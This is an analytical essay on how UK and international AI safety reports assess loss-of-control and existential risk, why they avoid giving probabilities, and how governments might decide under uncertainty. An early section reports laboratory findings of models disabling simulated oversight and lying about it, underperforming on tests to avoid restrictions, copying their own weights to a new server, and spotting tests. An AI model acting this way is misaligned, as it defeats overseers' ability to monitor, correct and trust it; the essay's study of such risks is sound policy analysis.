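The 2025 edition of Bengio's report lists ten abilities that, in some combination, might let an AI system undermine human control. They include deception, persuasion, hacking, self-replication and the ability to develop better AI. OpenAI tested o1, its 2024 reasoning model, for all ten or had others test it, and the tests found basic versions of several. Nobody knew which combination would be enough, and that would also depend on the safeguards around a system and the resources it could reach.

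Bengio then links the danger to the pace of progress more specifically than the UK government had. He writes that if progress is extremely rapid, nobody can rule out that AI will gain the necessary abilities within the next several years, but if it is slower, AI is unlikely to gain them in that time. The UK government's condition was only that "rapid" progress should continue. On Bengio's account, progress that is rapid but not extremely rapid would probably not produce the abilities within several years, though it might eventually.

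Experts disagreed widely about active loss of control in the same period. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest chance but considered it serious enough to deserve attention. The experts who thought it likely could hardly have expected slow progress. Suppose the necessary abilities are "unlikely" without extremely rapid progress, and "unlikely" means a 20% chance. Someone who accepts that figure and thinks loss of control more likely than not must put the chance of extremely rapid progress above 37.5%, even if she is certain that such progress would produce the abilities and that systems with those abilities would use them successfully. Much of the disagreement about loss of control could therefore come from disagreement about the pace of progress.

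A year later, Bengio and colleagues still judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities to pose the risk. They now said that a system would need the relevant capabilities, a propensity to use them against people's intentions, and a deployment environment that gave it the opportunity. The environment includes how critical the surrounding systems are and what resources and permissions the AI has. For example, an agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks.

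There was more evidence of worrying behaviour, mostly from laboratories. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. Others scored lower on tests of their abilities when told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. In at least one study, a model copied to a new server what researchers had presented as its own code and weights.

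In 2025, AI agents still lost track of longer tasks, often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles, and couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to get cloud computing resources. To escape control, a system would have to combine several abilities over a long period in the real world, which Bengio and colleagues thought that year's systems couldn't do.

Models have become better at telling tests apart from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. The judgment that systems lack these abilities rests largely on tests, and it will become harder to support if models keep getting better at recognising when they are being tested.

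### Annex A on existential risk

A separate passage in Annex A covers existential risk, which usually means a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. In it, the UK government finds "insufficient evidence to rule out" the threat, although many experts think it very unlikely and see few plausible ways for it to happen. Others doubt that anyone could independently test claims about hypothetical future systems.

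The passage describes three ways in which AI might cause a catastrophe:

- **Misalignment.** A self-improving system that can act in the physical world without oversight pursues its goals in a way that harms people, and avoids correction or shutdown.
- **Single point of failure.** Intense competition gives one company such a lead that many key systems depend on its model, and then they fail in unexpected ways.
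- **Overreliance.** People give AI more and more control over critical systems until they can't do without it, even though they don't fully understand it.

According to the experts GO-Science consulted, five capabilities could make an existential threat more likely: autonomy, evading shutdown or oversight, cooperating with other highly capable AI systems, self-improvement, and situational awareness. A system with situational awareness understands its own circumstances, such as whether it is in training or in use.

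All five matter much more for misalignment than for the other two pathways, because the failure of an ordinary model could cause a great deal of damage if enough hospitals, banks and power stations depended on it. It is harder to see how such a failure would threaten humanity's survival. The UK government describes the pathways as leading to "catastrophic or existential" risks without saying which pathway leads to which kind of risk. Misalignment needs the most progress, and it is probably also the pathway that could most easily lead to extinction.

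The UK government also says that to pose an existential risk, a model would have to manipulate important systems while making people's countermeasures ineffective. This condition fits misalignment well but overreliance less well, since overreliance would undermine countermeasures mainly by making people too dependent on the system to turn it off.

Experts disagreed about whether the five capabilities would appear only if people designed them, or could emerge as models improved. If they can emerge, progress could create them without anyone intending it, and the UK government notes that traditional bans work less well against capabilities that emerge than against those people design. Experts also disagreed about whether developers could build reliable ways to shut down a system that had them.

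### Is further progress necessary, and is it enough?

Active loss of control requires abilities that AI systems lacked when the reports appeared, so further progress is close to necessary for it. However, a weaker system might be able to undermine control if operators removed safeguards or connected AI to critical infrastructure, so the risk could rise even if AI stopped improving.

General progress is also less important than progress in particular abilities. In Annex A, the UK government points out that a model could greatly surpass people at some tasks, lag behind at others, and still be dangerous. We learn little about the risk from better mathematics scores if agents still lose track of long tasks. A modest overall improvement could matter a lot if it added the one missing ability.

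Bengio writes that predictions about capabilities justify concern about loss of control only if there is also reason to think that AI systems would use those capabilities harmfully. Some kinds of progress would reduce the risk by helping people oversee other AI systems. Losing control would also not always be catastrophic. Computer viruses, for example, have spread almost irreversibly for decades without causing the internet to collapse.

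The 2026 warning from the Government Office for Science about significant harm "even without dramatic capability improvements" is mostly compatible with the claim that progress is close to necessary, even though it covers AI systems operating outside human control. The warning excludes only dramatic improvements, not smaller ones, and its baseline is the more autonomous systems of 2026. A system could also do significant harm before its operators managed to stop it, whereas Bengio's definition of loss of control requires that people have no clear way to regain it.

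Catastrophes could happen even if AI is kept under control. As Bengio notes, people could use AI to cause one, or a fault in a widely used system could disrupt many critical services at once.

### Do future risks distract from present ones?

Some experts object that concern about future AI draws attention away from harm that AI is already causing. In Annex A, the UK government partly agrees, saying that it "would be inefficient" to focus on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones. But it argues that governments often don't have to choose, because many future risks will be more acute versions of today's. Work on present harms, it says, is therefore good preparation and shows which measures are effective.

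This reply is strongest where present and future harms have the same cause. In its discussion paper, the UK government describes discrimination by a biased model as a kind of alignment problem, because the system behaves in a way its developers didn't intend. Better ways to find out why a model behaves as it does would help with both bias and loss of control. The reply is weaker for risks with no close equivalent today. Work on bias in hiring, for example, will do little to prevent a system from copying itself to another server. The UK government claims only that present work prepares for "some" future risks.

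The reply also gives people who care mainly about present harms no reason to spend money on loss of control, although it does give those who care mainly about future risks a reason to work on present harms. Bengio offers the first group a separate argument in the 2025 edition. If the risk is substantial, dealing with it will take a lot of technical work and government preparation. There may not be time for this once the danger becomes clear if progress is extremely rapid and AI systems often hide their misalignment. He adds that governments must also consider the costs of preparing and the possibility that the risk never materialises.

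The objection applies more strongly to the 2026 edition, which left out bias and privacy to concentrate on emerging risks. Bengio and colleagues explain that deciding whether to act or wait is hardest where scientific understanding is weakest, and that other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, consider the broader effects of AI. This division of labour is reasonable if governments give those bodies as much attention as they give this report. The edition still covers some present harms, including scams, sexual images made without consent and cyberattacks.

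## Why the reports give no probability of catastrophe

Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe requires judging both how far AI will progress and what would happen if it got that far. The government and international reports give numbers for parts of the first judgment but mostly describe the second in words, and they don't combine the two into an overall probability.

### The figures the reports do give

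The most direct figures are estimates of when AI might match people at a wide range of tasks. The UK government gives some in its 2023 discussion paper and others in Annex A:

| Who made the estimate | Estimate | UK paper |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers, in some surveys | The median respondent gives human-level AI more than a 10% chance by 2035 | Discussion paper |
| Forecasters who extrapolate computing costs and research effort | Sometimes more than 10% by 2035 | Discussion paper |
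| Respondents to surveys from 2011 to 2022 | A 50% chance of human-level AI by dates from 2040 to 2068 | Annex A |
| Experts GO-Science consulted | A first artificial general intelligence (AGI) between 2025 and 2070, or never | Annex A |
| Several of those experts, at frontier laboratories | Some form of AGI possible within 5 to 10 years | Annex A |

Some of these estimates are more compatible than they look. Someone who gives human-level AI a 15% chance by 2035 and a 50% chance by 2060 agrees with both the first row and the third. She could also agree with the discussion paper's next remark, that many researchers, perhaps most, do not expect such AI within twenty years. The experts GO-Science consulted disagreed much more, since some did not consider AGI possible at all. Part of that disagreement may arise because experts define AGI in different ways.

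The UK government publishes these figures but warns that critics have faulted the surveys, that people have often predicted AI breakthroughs that never came, and that many of those who expect AGI soon have a commercial interest in it.

In the 2025 international edition, Bengio quantifies compute and data but describes the likelihood of losing control only in words. The 2026 edition has more forecasts, many of them from the Forecasting Research Institute. Experts gave a 50% chance that by 2027 AI would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a set of unpublished questions written by mathematicians. Their median forecast was that AI would use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030.

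One forecast in the 2026 edition comes close to giving a probability for a whole trajectory of AI progress. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues describe, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among "superforecasters", who are skilled at forecasting in general. Yet the same chapter gives no probabilities for the OECD's four scenarios and reports little expert consensus on which is most likely.

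The 2026 edition's executive summary gives no comparable figure for harms. Bengio and colleagues warn at the start of the chapter on risks that including a risk there doesn't necessarily mean it is likely or severe. The warning is fair, but it is in some tension with one of the edition's aims, since they write that governments started the series so that institutions could act in proportion to the severity and likelihood of the risks.

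### What "cannot rule out" and "many experts" convey

The UK government's main statement about existential risk in Annex A is that there is too little evidence to rule it out. That would be true whether the chance was one in a million or one in two. Ruling the risk out would require showing that no future system could ever pose it, and nobody can test systems that don't exist, so the statement would probably still be true after a great deal of reassuring research. Readers can take it as an official admission of danger or as the kind of thing officials say about anything remote, depending on how worried they are.

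Bengio's wording in 2025 is vague in the same way. He wrote that AI gaining the abilities to escape control within several years is "impossible to rule out" if progress is extremely rapid and "unlikely" if it is slower. He clearly means that faster progress makes these abilities more likely, but his words don't imply it, because an event that is "impossible to rule out" could have a 5% chance and an "unlikely" one could have a 30% chance.

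The phrase "many experts" is no more precise. In the discussion paper's section on loss of control, the UK government writes that many experts think the likelihood is very low and that many experts are concerned it is a real possibility. An expert who puts the chance at 2% could belong to both groups. She might reasonably call it very low and still worry about it, because the loss could be permanent. The two groups could also disagree widely, with one putting the chance at 0.01% and the other at 50%.

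It is also unclear how many experts "many" refers to. GO-Science consulted more than 50 people for Annex A, so it could have asked them all the same question and reported how many gave each answer. The question would have needed careful wording, because the paper's description of the threat changes slightly. In the executive summary, the experts' doubts follow a sentence about AI that is misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled, but the main text leaves out misuse. This could affect the answers, since someone who thinks AI will never act against people on its own might still worry that terrorists will use it.

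A probability of catastrophe depends as much on the period as on the event. In the executive summary of the 2025 edition, Bengio reports that experts disagree about the likelihood of loss of control "within the next several years". The key points of the chapter on that risk include the same sentence without the time frame. An expert who thinks loss of control is implausible by 2030 but likely by 2100 could therefore appear on either side of the disagreement. Some of the outcomes would also be much worse than others, and only some experts take marginalisation or extinction seriously. Any figure would need a defined event and a date, so having to produce one would have removed some of the vagueness.

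### The reasons the authors give

In Annex A, the UK government calls quantitative forecasting "a limited tool". Forecasters have to make assumptions about the future, often come from a narrow range of fields, and have frequently over- or underestimated how fast technology would advance. They may also miss things that are hard to model, such as what people could do by combining several AI systems, or how law, workplace culture and public attitudes will affect the use of AI. Surveys also use different questions and definitions, some are small or badly designed, and the people who respond may not be typical.

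These are good reasons to be careful with every forecast, but they don't explain why the UK government reports some figures and not others. It reports the results of surveys about human-level AI, which have all of these faults. By 2023 researchers had also asked experts and forecasters about extinction, and the government could have reported those answers with the same warnings. The government also says that forecasting works better in combination with qualitative insight, which is an argument for using both.

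Two other remarks in Annex A explain the difference better. A new risk materialises only if the strategies for managing it also fail, which is hard to predict precisely. There are also no agreed ways to measure the most dangerous characteristics of AI systems, and protective ones such as controllability and alignment are hard to quantify too. Forecasters of human-level AI can at least start from trends in computing and test scores, but to forecast catastrophe they would need to know how well safeguards will work on systems nobody has built. The UK government doesn't give either remark as its reason for leaving out a probability, so this explanation is an inference.

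The Government Office for Science is more direct in its 2026 scenarios, stating that estimating the likelihood of each scenario is outside the report's scope. It argues that scenarios are for "deep uncertainty", where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and that, unlike with risk, collecting more data or calculating probabilities cannot resolve this uncertainty. Economists often trace this distinction to Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated risks with known odds, such as those an insurer covers, from uncertainties whose odds nobody has a sound basis for calculating.

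The argument is weaker than it sounds, because a probability describes how uncertain someone is and doesn't have to resolve that uncertainty. Someone can know that a die has a one-in-six chance of landing on six without knowing what the next roll will be. The point about data is also doubtful, because after three more years of evidence GO-Science itself dropped the idea that AI would conclusively disappoint. It makes other judgments of likelihood too, such as that AI systems will "likely" operate more autonomously by 2030.

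GO-Science mentions a better reason for omitting probabilities, although it doesn't present it as one. It says its scenarios are not mutually exclusive, and that the real future will contain elements of each or move from one to another. A detailed story about jobs, alliances and open-weight models has almost no chance of coming true in every detail, so it isn't clear what a 20% chance of the Slow Burn scenario would mean. This objection applies much less to probabilities for the three trajectories. Progress will slow, continue or take off, and forecasters could give each outcome a probability if the boundaries between them were clear.

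Expert disagreement is the closest thing to a stated reason in the international reports. Bengio writes that experts disagree about how likely AI is to undermine control because the evidence is mixed on whether it will gain the abilities to do so and whether it would use them. The rule that the writers must record disagreement probably matters too, since a single figure would hide it. But neither edition gives this rule as the reason, and writers can express disagreement in numbers, as Bengio and colleagues did in 2026 when they reported 20% from one group of forecasters and 8% from another.

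Understandable political caution may also have played a part, though this too is only an inference. If a government-backed report had put the risk of catastrophe at 3%, that number would have dominated the coverage, and panel members from some 30 countries would have had to comment on it.

### How a total probability would work

The law of total probability, which gave the engineer's chance of a flood, also gives the overall risk of catastrophe. Trajectories of AI progress take the place of the weather, and Σ is the sum over all of them:

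P(catastrophe) = Σ P(trajectory) × P(catastrophe | trajectory)

The trajectories must not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility. Suppose there are three, and that everyone agrees on the risk in each. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Trajectory | Risk if it occurs | Weights of someone who expects slow progress | Weights of someone who expects fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|
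| Slow | 0.1% | 50% | 10% |
| Rapid | 1% | 40% | 40% |
| Extremely rapid | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| **Total risk** | | **1.45%** | **5.4%** |

The first total is

0.5 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.45%

and the second is

0.1 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% ≈ 5.4%

The two people's totals differ almost fourfold. Extremely rapid progress contributes more than two thirds of the first person's total, though she gives it only a 10% chance. Changing the balance between slow and rapid progress would not change her total very much, but a small change in the probability of extremely rapid progress would change it a lot.

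Without weights, the total could lie anywhere from 0.1%, if slow progress were certain, to 10%, if extremely rapid progress were certain. Bengio gives no weights for the three speeds in the 2025 edition, so even if he had given a risk for each speed, a reader could work out only a range.

The pilot study in the 2026 edition would narrow the range considerably. If extremely rapid progress has a probability of 8%, as the superforecasters estimated, and the split of the other 92% between slow and rapid progress is unknown, the total probability of catastrophe would be between about 0.9% and 1.7%. With the specialists' estimate of 20%, it would be between about 2.1% and 2.8%. This is only an illustration, because the forecasters were asked about a tripling of the recent pace over the next few years, which doesn't quite match any of the reports' trajectories. But it shows that even a rough probability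 for the fastest trajectory can be very informative.

Bengio and colleagues also report that this estimate rose to 18% on the assumption that AI systems would outperform human researchers on month-long projects. This must be the superforecasters' estimate, because the specialists were already at 20%. If the superforecasters were one person, her overall 8% would be a weighted average of 18% if the assumption held and some lower figure if it didn't. Even if the lower figure were zero, she could give the assumption at most a 44% chance, since 0.44 × 18% is about 8%. Medians from a group need not obey this limit, but the calculation shows how conditional and overall forecasts constrain each other.

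Calculating the total risk requires both the weights for the trajectories and the table's other column, the risk under each trajectory. Suppose everyone accepts the first person's weights, but the risk under extremely rapid progress could be anything from 1% to 50%. The total then ranges from 0.55% to 5.45%, a nearly tenfold difference. The reports give no figures for these conditional risks either, so better forecasts of AI progress would not be enough to produce an overall probability. Someone would also have to estimate how often very capable systems would resist control and how often people would fail to stop them.

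### What officials do with other risks

The British government does put numbers on other rare disasters. In the 2023 edition of its National Risk Register, which came out two months before the AI papers, officials sorted risks into five bands of likelihood:

| Score | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

For accidents and natural hazards, the figure is the chance of a "reasonable worst-case scenario" within five years. Officials put a pandemic in the fourth band. Bands this wide avoid false precision but still distinguish a barely conceivable disaster from one a government should expect within a generation.

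AI catastrophes have no historical record, unlike pandemics, which makes them harder to score but not impossible. Officials already score terrorist and other hostile attacks that have never happened in the UK, using the intentions and abilities of possible attackers and the vulnerability of their targets. The UK government's account of loss of control has a similar structure, covering an AI system's disposition, its capabilities and the countermeasures against it. A bigger difficulty is that the AI systems in question don't exist yet, whereas intelligence agencies can study existing terrorist groups.

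Officials gave AI no score in the 2023 register. They listed it as a chronic risk, meaning a continuing challenge that gradually wears down the economy, communities or national security. That category suits AI's effects on misinformation or jobs, which are not single events, but it suits a sudden loss of control much less well, since that would be an event like the others in the register.

British intelligence analysts use a different scale, known as the probability yardstick, to give everyday phrases a fixed meaning:

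| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

Some of these phrases also appear in Annex A. On the yardstick, the UK government's judgment that AI is "almost certain" to become more capable, provided the inputs last, would mean a chance of at least 95%. The executive summary also reports that many experts consider an existential threat "highly unlikely", which would mean 10% to 20% on the yardstick. That is alarmingly high for a threat to humanity's survival. The main text uses "very low likelihood" instead, so the experts presumably meant something much smaller. Officials used to the yardstick could overestimate the probability the experts meant by a factor of ten or more.

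The yardstick would not have helped much, because its lowest phrase covers everything up to about 5%. A 4% chance and a one-in-a-million chance would both count as remote, yet they would justify very different amounts of effort. The risk register's bands would distinguish low probabilities better.

American practice is closer to that of the AI reports. In 2022 Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic risks, which Henry Willis and colleagues at the research organisation RAND published in 2024. They compared AI with nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Geologists and astronomers can estimate how often large eruptions and impacts occur. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, and Willis and colleagues did not give a numerical probability for one.

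### The same dispute over climate scenarios

Climate scientists had this argument more than twenty years earlier. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100, called them equally sound, and gave them no probabilities. The panel then used the scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8 degrees Celsius by 2100.

Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in *Nature* in May 2001 that policymakers needed to know whether 5.8 degrees was a serious prospect or a remote one, and that they couldn't judge this from the range alone. If the experts who built the scenarios declined to judge their likelihood, he argued, people who knew less would pick scenarios arbitrarily and treat the results as probabilities.

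Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal two months later. They thought that probability as natural scientists use it does not apply to social systems, because nobody can rerun the twenty-first century to see how often people choose coal, and because each scenario depends on its own assumptions about population, technology and politics. They also thought that experts could produce numbers if asked, but that the numbers would make the uncertainty look much smaller than it was.

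Both arguments apply to AI. The speed of AI progress depends partly on physical limits, which engineers can estimate, and partly on what investors and governments decide to do. Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection is strongest where human choices matter most. It is weaker over short periods, and the AI scenarios of 2026 run for only about four years, compared with a century for the climate scenarios. Many of the choices that will shape the next few years of AI are already visible in orders for chips and data centres.

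Later experience with climate scenarios supported Schneider's warning. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained in *Nature* that researchers and journalists were misusing a newer scenario, RCP8.5. Its designers had meant it to explore an unlikely future with very high emissions, but many studies presented it as "business as usual", the outcome to expect if governments did nothing more. Hausfather and Peters wanted researchers to say how likely their scenarios were.

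Readers could mistake an AI scenario for a forecast. Some may do this with Take-Off because it is the most dramatic of GO-Science's scenarios and the easiest to remember. Others may treat the middle trajectory as the official forecast because it continues current trends and sits between a slower and a faster one. GO-Science says clearly that none of the scenarios is a prediction, but Hausfather and Peters found that people misread the climate scenario RCP8.5 as the expected outcome even though its designers had not offered it as one.

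### Should the reports have given a number?

In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against giving a probability of catastrophe. Narayanan reviewed the UK discussion paper and was a senior adviser on the 2025 and 2026 international editions, and Kapoor was in the writing group for both editions.

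Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people usually justify a probability either by counting past cases, as an insurer does, or by calculating from a well-tested theory, as an astronomer does for an asteroid's path. Neither method works for extinction caused by AI, because there are no similar past cases and no theory that predicts it. Forecasters can then rely only on personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider little better than guesswork on this question. They conclude that governments should not base policy on such judgments.

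Forecasters' track records don't show whose probability of catastrophe to trust. Good forecasters earn their reputations on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and few of those questions concern very rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of unrelated disasters a 1% chance, and another gives each 0.01%. Even if none of the first 300 disasters happened, that result would have had a 5% chance on the first forecaster's figures. It would take hundreds of cases to show which forecaster was better, even though their estimates differ a hundredfold.

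The estimates that do exist also differ so widely that a report giving only one of them would mislead its readers. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The participants had spent months debating the question and had a financial incentive to persuade one another, but the gap remained. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and 2.13%.

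However, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also counts against the words that the reports use instead of probabilities. The UK government had to rely on the same kind of personal judgment to write that many experts consider the likelihood "very low" as a forecaster does to say 1%. If that judgment has no sound basis, expressing it in words doesn't provide one and makes the claim harder to check.

*A Better Crystal Ball*, a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* essay by the forecasting researchers Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, proposes a way to combine scenario planning with forecasting. Scenario planners are good at imagining very different futures, but they don't say which one the world is heading towards. Forecasters can give accurate probabilities, but mainly for narrow questions about the near future. Scoblic and Tetlock suggest identifying early events that would be signs of each scenario. Forecasters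 then estimate the chances of those events, and planners revise their view of the scenarios as the outcomes become known.

This method would suit AI progress well. If AI were heading for a take-off, one would expect the length of the tasks it can complete to grow faster and faster, and AI to do more of the work in AI laboratories. Forecasters could estimate both for the following year, and readers could soon check their accuracy. Bengio and colleagues already had most of what this method needs in 2026, when they included forecasts and scenarios in the same chapter.

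Early signs can show which trajectory the world is on, but they are less useful for estimating how likely a catastrophe would be at the end of it. Incidents in which AI systems evade oversight would be some evidence, but researchers would still have to judge what these incidents imply about much more capable systems.

Another argument against refusing to give probabilities is that readers have to assume some anyway. A minister who spends nothing on preparing for a take-off is treating it as very unlikely. When the Department of Health and Social Care left out both of GO-Science's slow scenarios, it in effect gave slow progress no weight in its planning. It may have had good reasons, but the scenarios came with no expert estimate of their likelihood to compare with its choice.

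A published number can also do harm. Newspapers would probably repeat "3%" without the date, the definition or the names of those who disagreed, and officials might stop thinking about possibilities that the forecasters had missed. These are strong reasons not to publish a single official probability of extinction, and omitting one was probably right. They are weaker reasons not to give rough weights for each trajectory, or not to report the full spread of experts' estimates for a defined event by a defined date.

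In 2023, the UK government gave several estimates for human-level AI, said roughly where they came from and explained why readers should be cautious. It could have done the same for loss of control. Readers would then have known whether the many experts who thought it very unlikely and the many who were concerned about it differed by one percentage point or by fifty.

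## What can be decided from a range without probabilities

A government that has a range of possible futures but no probabilities for them still has to decide what to do this year. The international reports are not allowed to recommend policies, and in the 2025 edition Bengio leaves it to policymakers to choose how cautious to be. Bengio and colleagues come closest to giving advice in the 2026 edition, where they call contingency planning across several scenarios essential because governments could underestimate new capabilities or overreact to advances that never become useful in practice. The Government Office for Science offers more practical help with exercises that officials can run on their own plans. Some decisions can be made this way without a forecast, but others still depend on how likely each future is.

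### The evidence dilemma

Bengio calls the problem the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly and evidence about its effects arrives slowly, so policymakers often have to assess an advance before they know much about it. Measures taken early might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or even make it too late to reduce the risk if capabilities leap suddenly.

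Bengio's example of a sudden risk is cheating with AI in schools and universities, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. He argues that the faster a risk emerges, the harder it is to manage by reacting and the more valuable preparation becomes. The choice between acting and waiting therefore depends partly on the pace of progress. If AI improves slowly, governments can deal with many harms as they appear.

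In 2025, the worst outcome of early action that Bengio described was that the effort might be wasted. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues add that early measures might do harm, or that ineffective ones might become entrenched.

They also explain why the evidence is slow to arrive. Developers can't reliably predict how a new model will behave, companies keep much of what they know private, and a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Waiting doesn't remove any of these obstacles. If a company keeps its test results private, a government that waits another year still won't have them. The dilemma is real, but waiting brings only the evidence that somebody is collecting and willing to share.

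### Measures that wait for a trigger

One response is to decide now what to do later. Bengio describes early warning systems and risk management frameworks that may ease the dilemma. Some trigger predetermined measures when new evidence of a risk appears, while others require a developer to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. That evidence can be a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Safety cases are common in aerospace and rail.

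Triggers and safety cases differ most when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous. Under a trigger, the developer carries on until someone finds a problem, whereas under a safety case it can't release the model until it has argued that the model is safe enough. Since evidence about advanced AI is often thin, choosing between them is largely a matter of deciding how cautious to be.

Companies have mostly used triggers, in the form of "if-then commitments". For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help novices build biological or chemical weapons, the developer will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time. Bengio and colleagues compare the frameworks companies had published by the end of 2025. OpenAI's framework set two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI would require safeguards at the lower level, and at the higher level it would halt further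 development until the safeguards met a stricter standard. Meta said in its framework that it would not release a model that reached its "high" level and would stop developing one that reached "critical".

A developer can make a commitment like this without knowing when such a model will arrive. It will already have agreed on a response if progress accelerates, and if progress stalls, it never has to apply the measures and has little to do beyond the testing.

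Several developers responded in this way in 2025 when they added safeguards to new models. Some of the models had set off early warnings, and the developers could not rule out that others had crossed a threshold. The companies acted on a phrase as vague as "could not rule out" because they had already said which capability they meant and what they would do about it.

A trigger works only if somebody notices that the model has reached it, which is harder when the model can recognise when it is being tested. The warning also has to come early enough for people to put safeguards in place before the harm occurs, and the faster AI improves, the less time they have.

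Choosing what to measure is also hard. Capabilities are to some extent observable, but as Bengio notes, a capability assessment is not a full risk assessment. A threshold for the risk itself would be more direct, but it requires the estimates that are missing. Training compute is easy to measure, and developers know it long before any harm occurs, but it is an unreliable guide to danger. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, after four years a developer can get the same performance with about 1/81 of the compute, so a fixed threshold would miss models it was meant to cover. Developers can also improve a model by using more compute when it answers, which a training compute threshold does not count.

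Enforcement is weaker still. When the 2026 edition appeared, most of these commitments were voluntary, and outsiders had done little to check whether companies kept them. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

### Working backwards, stress tests and shocks

In its first scenario report, the Government Office for Science recommended three exercises, which don't require anyone to say how likely a scenario is.

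The first is backcasting. In the updated version described in Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), a team of officials picks a desirable scenario, works backwards from 2030 to today, and lists the actions and policies needed along the way. It then identifies what the UK can control and which measures would help in more than one future. The team can start from a preference instead of a forecast, but the plan may be of little use if the world is heading towards a different future.

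In stress-testing, officials take one policy and ask how it would perform in every scenario. Suppose the UK licensed the companies that train the largest models. In Transformation Economy, where two American companies supply most of the AI people rely on, the licence would cover nearly everything important. In Open Frontier, anyone can download a capable model and remove its safeguards, so much of the danger would fall outside the licence. In Take-Off, the US government controls access to the leading systems, and a British licence might have little force. Officials can find these two serious weaknesses without estimating any probabilities, but to decide whether they are worth fixing, they would need to judge how likely those scenarios are.

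The remaining exercise tests plans against unexpected shocks, such as a fault in a model that many critical services share. A department could ask how long it would keep working if its main AI supplier failed overnight. The answer would be useful however fast AI progresses.

The 2026 guidance also tells departments to ask how they would know which future they were moving towards and what they would need to measure to find out. The answers would give them the kind of early signs that Scoblic and Tetlock recommend watching.

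The first report also named three "low regret" areas, where action looked useful whichever scenario came about:

- **Bias.** People will use AI less if it is unfair, or if they believe it is, so reducing bias is likely to be part of any good future.
- **Skills and awareness.** Every scenario looks better if more people and organisations in the UK can use AI safely and effectively.
- **International collaboration.** Problems are harder to manage when the measures against them are not global.

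These measures are sensible, but they were among the least controversial a government could take. Collaboration may also be hard to achieve, since no scenario in that set scores above 3 out of 5 for global cooperation. The Government Office for Science left the harder questions open as trade-offs, such as how openly developers should share powerful models, whether AI should advance more slowly so that regulators can keep up, and who should benefit. Looking for measures that work in every scenario doesn't settle these questions, because a policy that suits one scenario may be a mistake in another. Open models are a cheap way to spread the benefits of AI if it stays fairly weak, but they could be very dangerous if it becomes capable enough to help build weapons.

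According to the Government Office for Science, departments across government have used the first set of scenarios to stress-test policies, and the scenarios are in regular demand. This suggests that officials find them usable, but it does not show that they improved any policy. If a department leaves out the scenarios with slow progress, as the Department of Health and Social Care did, its plan may pass every test and still fail if progress slows.

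### A worked example

Suppose a government must either act early against a risk or wait, and that AI progress will either slow or accelerate. The costs below are invented, and could be in billions of pounds:

| | Progress slows | Progress accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act early | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 80 |

The regret of a choice is how much more it costs than the best choice in the same future. If progress slows, acting early costs 10 when waiting would have cost nothing, so the regret is 10. If progress accelerates, waiting costs 100 when acting early would have cost 20, so the regret is 80. A government that wants to minimize its largest possible regret will therefore act early, and it can decide this without knowing how likely each future is.

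Alternatively, it could choose the lower expected cost. If p is the chance that progress accelerates, the expected costs are

Act early: 10 × (1 − p) + 20 × p = 10 + 10p

Wait: 100p

The two are equal when p is 1/9, or about 11%. Waiting is cheaper on average only if acceleration is less likely than that.

The government doesn't need to know p exactly. If one adviser says 15% and another says 60%, they disagree widely but should give the same advice. More precision helps only if the plausible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, which they may well do. In the 2026 edition's pilot study, superforecasters put the chance of a sharp acceleration at 8% and specialists put it at 20%. At 8%, waiting has an expected cost of 8 and acting early 10.8. At 20%, waiting costs 20 and acting early 12. With these invented costs, the better policy would depend on which group's estimate the government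 used.

With two choices and two futures, the regret rule always gives the same answer as minimizing expected cost would if both futures were equally likely. A government that uses the rule because it refuses to assign probabilities therefore acts as though acceleration had a 50% chance.

The answer also depends heavily on the costs. If waiting costs only 25 when progress accelerates, the largest regret from waiting falls to 5, and the government should wait unless acceleration is more than about 67% likely.

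A third option can change the decision. Suppose the government pays 2 for a warning system. If progress slows, the government pays nothing more. If progress accelerates, it acts after the warning, somewhat late, at a total cost of 28. This option has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of acceleration is between about 3% and 50%, so the superforecasters and the specialists could both support it. Its largest regret is 8, which is lower than the largest regret of either other option.

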